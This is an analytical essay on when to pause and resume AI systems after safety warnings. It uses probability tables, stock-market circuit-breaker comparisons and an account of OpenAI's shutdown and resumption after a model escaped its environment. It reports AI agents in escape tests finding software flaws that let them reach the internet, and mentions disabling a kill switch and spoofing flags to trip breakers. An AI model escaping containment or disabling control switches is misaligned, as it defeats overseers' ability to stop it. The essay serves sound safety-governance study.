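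The test counts reports, but in an emergency what matters is the time each report takes. Another report is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision, and if the mistakes it is likely to prevent would do more harm than the delay. That second condition depends on whether the system is on or off in the meantime. If q is the chance of a real problem on the evidence so far, the system should be off during the wait when

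q × harm per day of dangerous use > (1 − q) × harm per needless day off

| Reports so far (illustration) | Chance of a real problem | Keep the system off if a dangerous day is at least this many times as bad as a needless day off |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 7% | 12 |
| One warning, one clean | 1.8% | 56 |
| One warning, two clean | 0.4% | 250 |
| One warning, three clean | 0.09% | 1,130 |
| One warning, four clean | 0.02% | 5,070 |

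If a day of dangerous operation is 100 times as bad as a day of needless shutdown, the system should stop at the first warning, stay off after one clean report, and return after a second. A provisional pause should therefore end as soon as the evidence allows, even if its full 24 hours have not passed. This would remove many of the hours offline that make short pauses unpopular.

### Triggers that need no approval

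Stock exchanges can halt trading without anyone's approval. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current thresholds, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The two shorter halts do not apply late in the afternoon. The 7 per cent threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened on schedule each time.

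Under such a rule, approval takes no time, nobody can lobby against a halt before it starts, and everyone knows when it will end. An AI developer could similarly pause a feature if confirmed attacks or customer complaints passed a set number in an hour. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The September run shows that an automatic stop may fail, and that staff may not know what to do when it does.

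A badly chosen trigger can cause the problem it is meant to contain. In January 2016 China introduced stock market circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. They closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended them. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the next threshold halted trading.

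A share index is also hard to manipulate, since moving it by 7 per cent takes an enormous amount of money. Flooding a chatbot with suspicious requests costs little, so a rival or prankster could trip a breaker that only counted flags. Requiring staff to confirm a sample of the flags would make this harder but bring back some of the delay.

If Control Room fails, the models automatically refuse every research request until it is working again. This prevents an attacker from escaping control by disabling the switch, but it interrupts the work of OpenAI's researchers. In a product used by hospitals, the same design would needlessly pause service for every customer whenever the software failed, so it would need a fallback such as an older model.

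### Stricter rules for resuming

OpenAI has asked for more evidence before resuming when the problem was more serious. The user alone may resume a single interrupted session of the long-running model described earlier. After the full pause, however, OpenAI restored even limited access only once it had built new tests and safeguards. In September it promised to resume training and tool use with its most capable models only after confirming that the gap had closed and testing the system again. It also abandoned training of the model that had got out.

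In those tests, teams of AI agents told to try to escape found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

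A stricter rule for resuming makes sense partly because the chance of a serious problem rises from 1 per cent before a review to an average of 53 per cent after the panel has confirmed a pause. Three warnings out of five were enough to stop the system, but bringing the chance back below 1 per cent takes four clean independent reports. These reports should also include a rerun of the test that found the problem, since otherwise they may only confirm that other tests still miss it.

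Another reason is that a company losing money every day will want another vote soon after the panel refuses. The table is based on the assumption that each evaluator would approve a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time and a harmless one 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors in every vote.

| Approvals needed to resume, out of five (illustration) | Dangerous system returns after one ballot | Dangerous system returns within ten ballots | Harmless system stays off after one ballot |
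|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 45% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 41% |

If restoring a system takes three approvals, a persistent company has nearly an even chance of getting a dangerous one back within ten ballots. Requiring four approvals reduces that chance to about one in 15, and a harmless system still usually returns at the first ballot. Real evaluators tend to repeat their mistakes, so ten ballots would help the company less than these figures suggest, unless repeated voting also made the panel more likely to give in. Allowing a new ballot only when there is new evidence would limit both the company's extra chances and the pressure on the panel.

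### Pauses that never end

Requirements for resuming can also become impossible to meet. If OpenAI had promised to wait until nobody could find another weakness, the later findings suggest that it might still be waiting. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, has argued that a pause should last until a company meets a safety standard, not for a fixed time. This prevents a company from restarting merely because two weeks have passed, but it works only if someone defines the standard and checks that the company has met it.

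The people who decide whether to restore a paused system may also have little reason to hurry. Someone who wrongly approves its return will have to explain the decision, but few people will ask why a harmless system stayed off for another month. If the system stays off by default, as in the earlier example of a divided board, the pause can become permanent without anyone voting to withdraw the system.

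The best time to set the conditions for return is when the panel confirms the pause, before either side knows the test results. The panel could then have a deadline to either restore the system or publish which conditions remain unmet. The deadline could trigger a partial return, such as an older version or access with the disputed feature turned off. It should not restore full use automatically, because that would reward a company for stalling. OpenAI took a similarly gradual approach when it decided to bring back research jobs one at a time.

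New evidence should also change how long people are willing to wait. After the four clean reports in the example, the chance of a real problem is about 0.3 per cent. Keeping the system off is then justified only if a day of dangerous use would do at least 370 times as much harm as another needless day without it.
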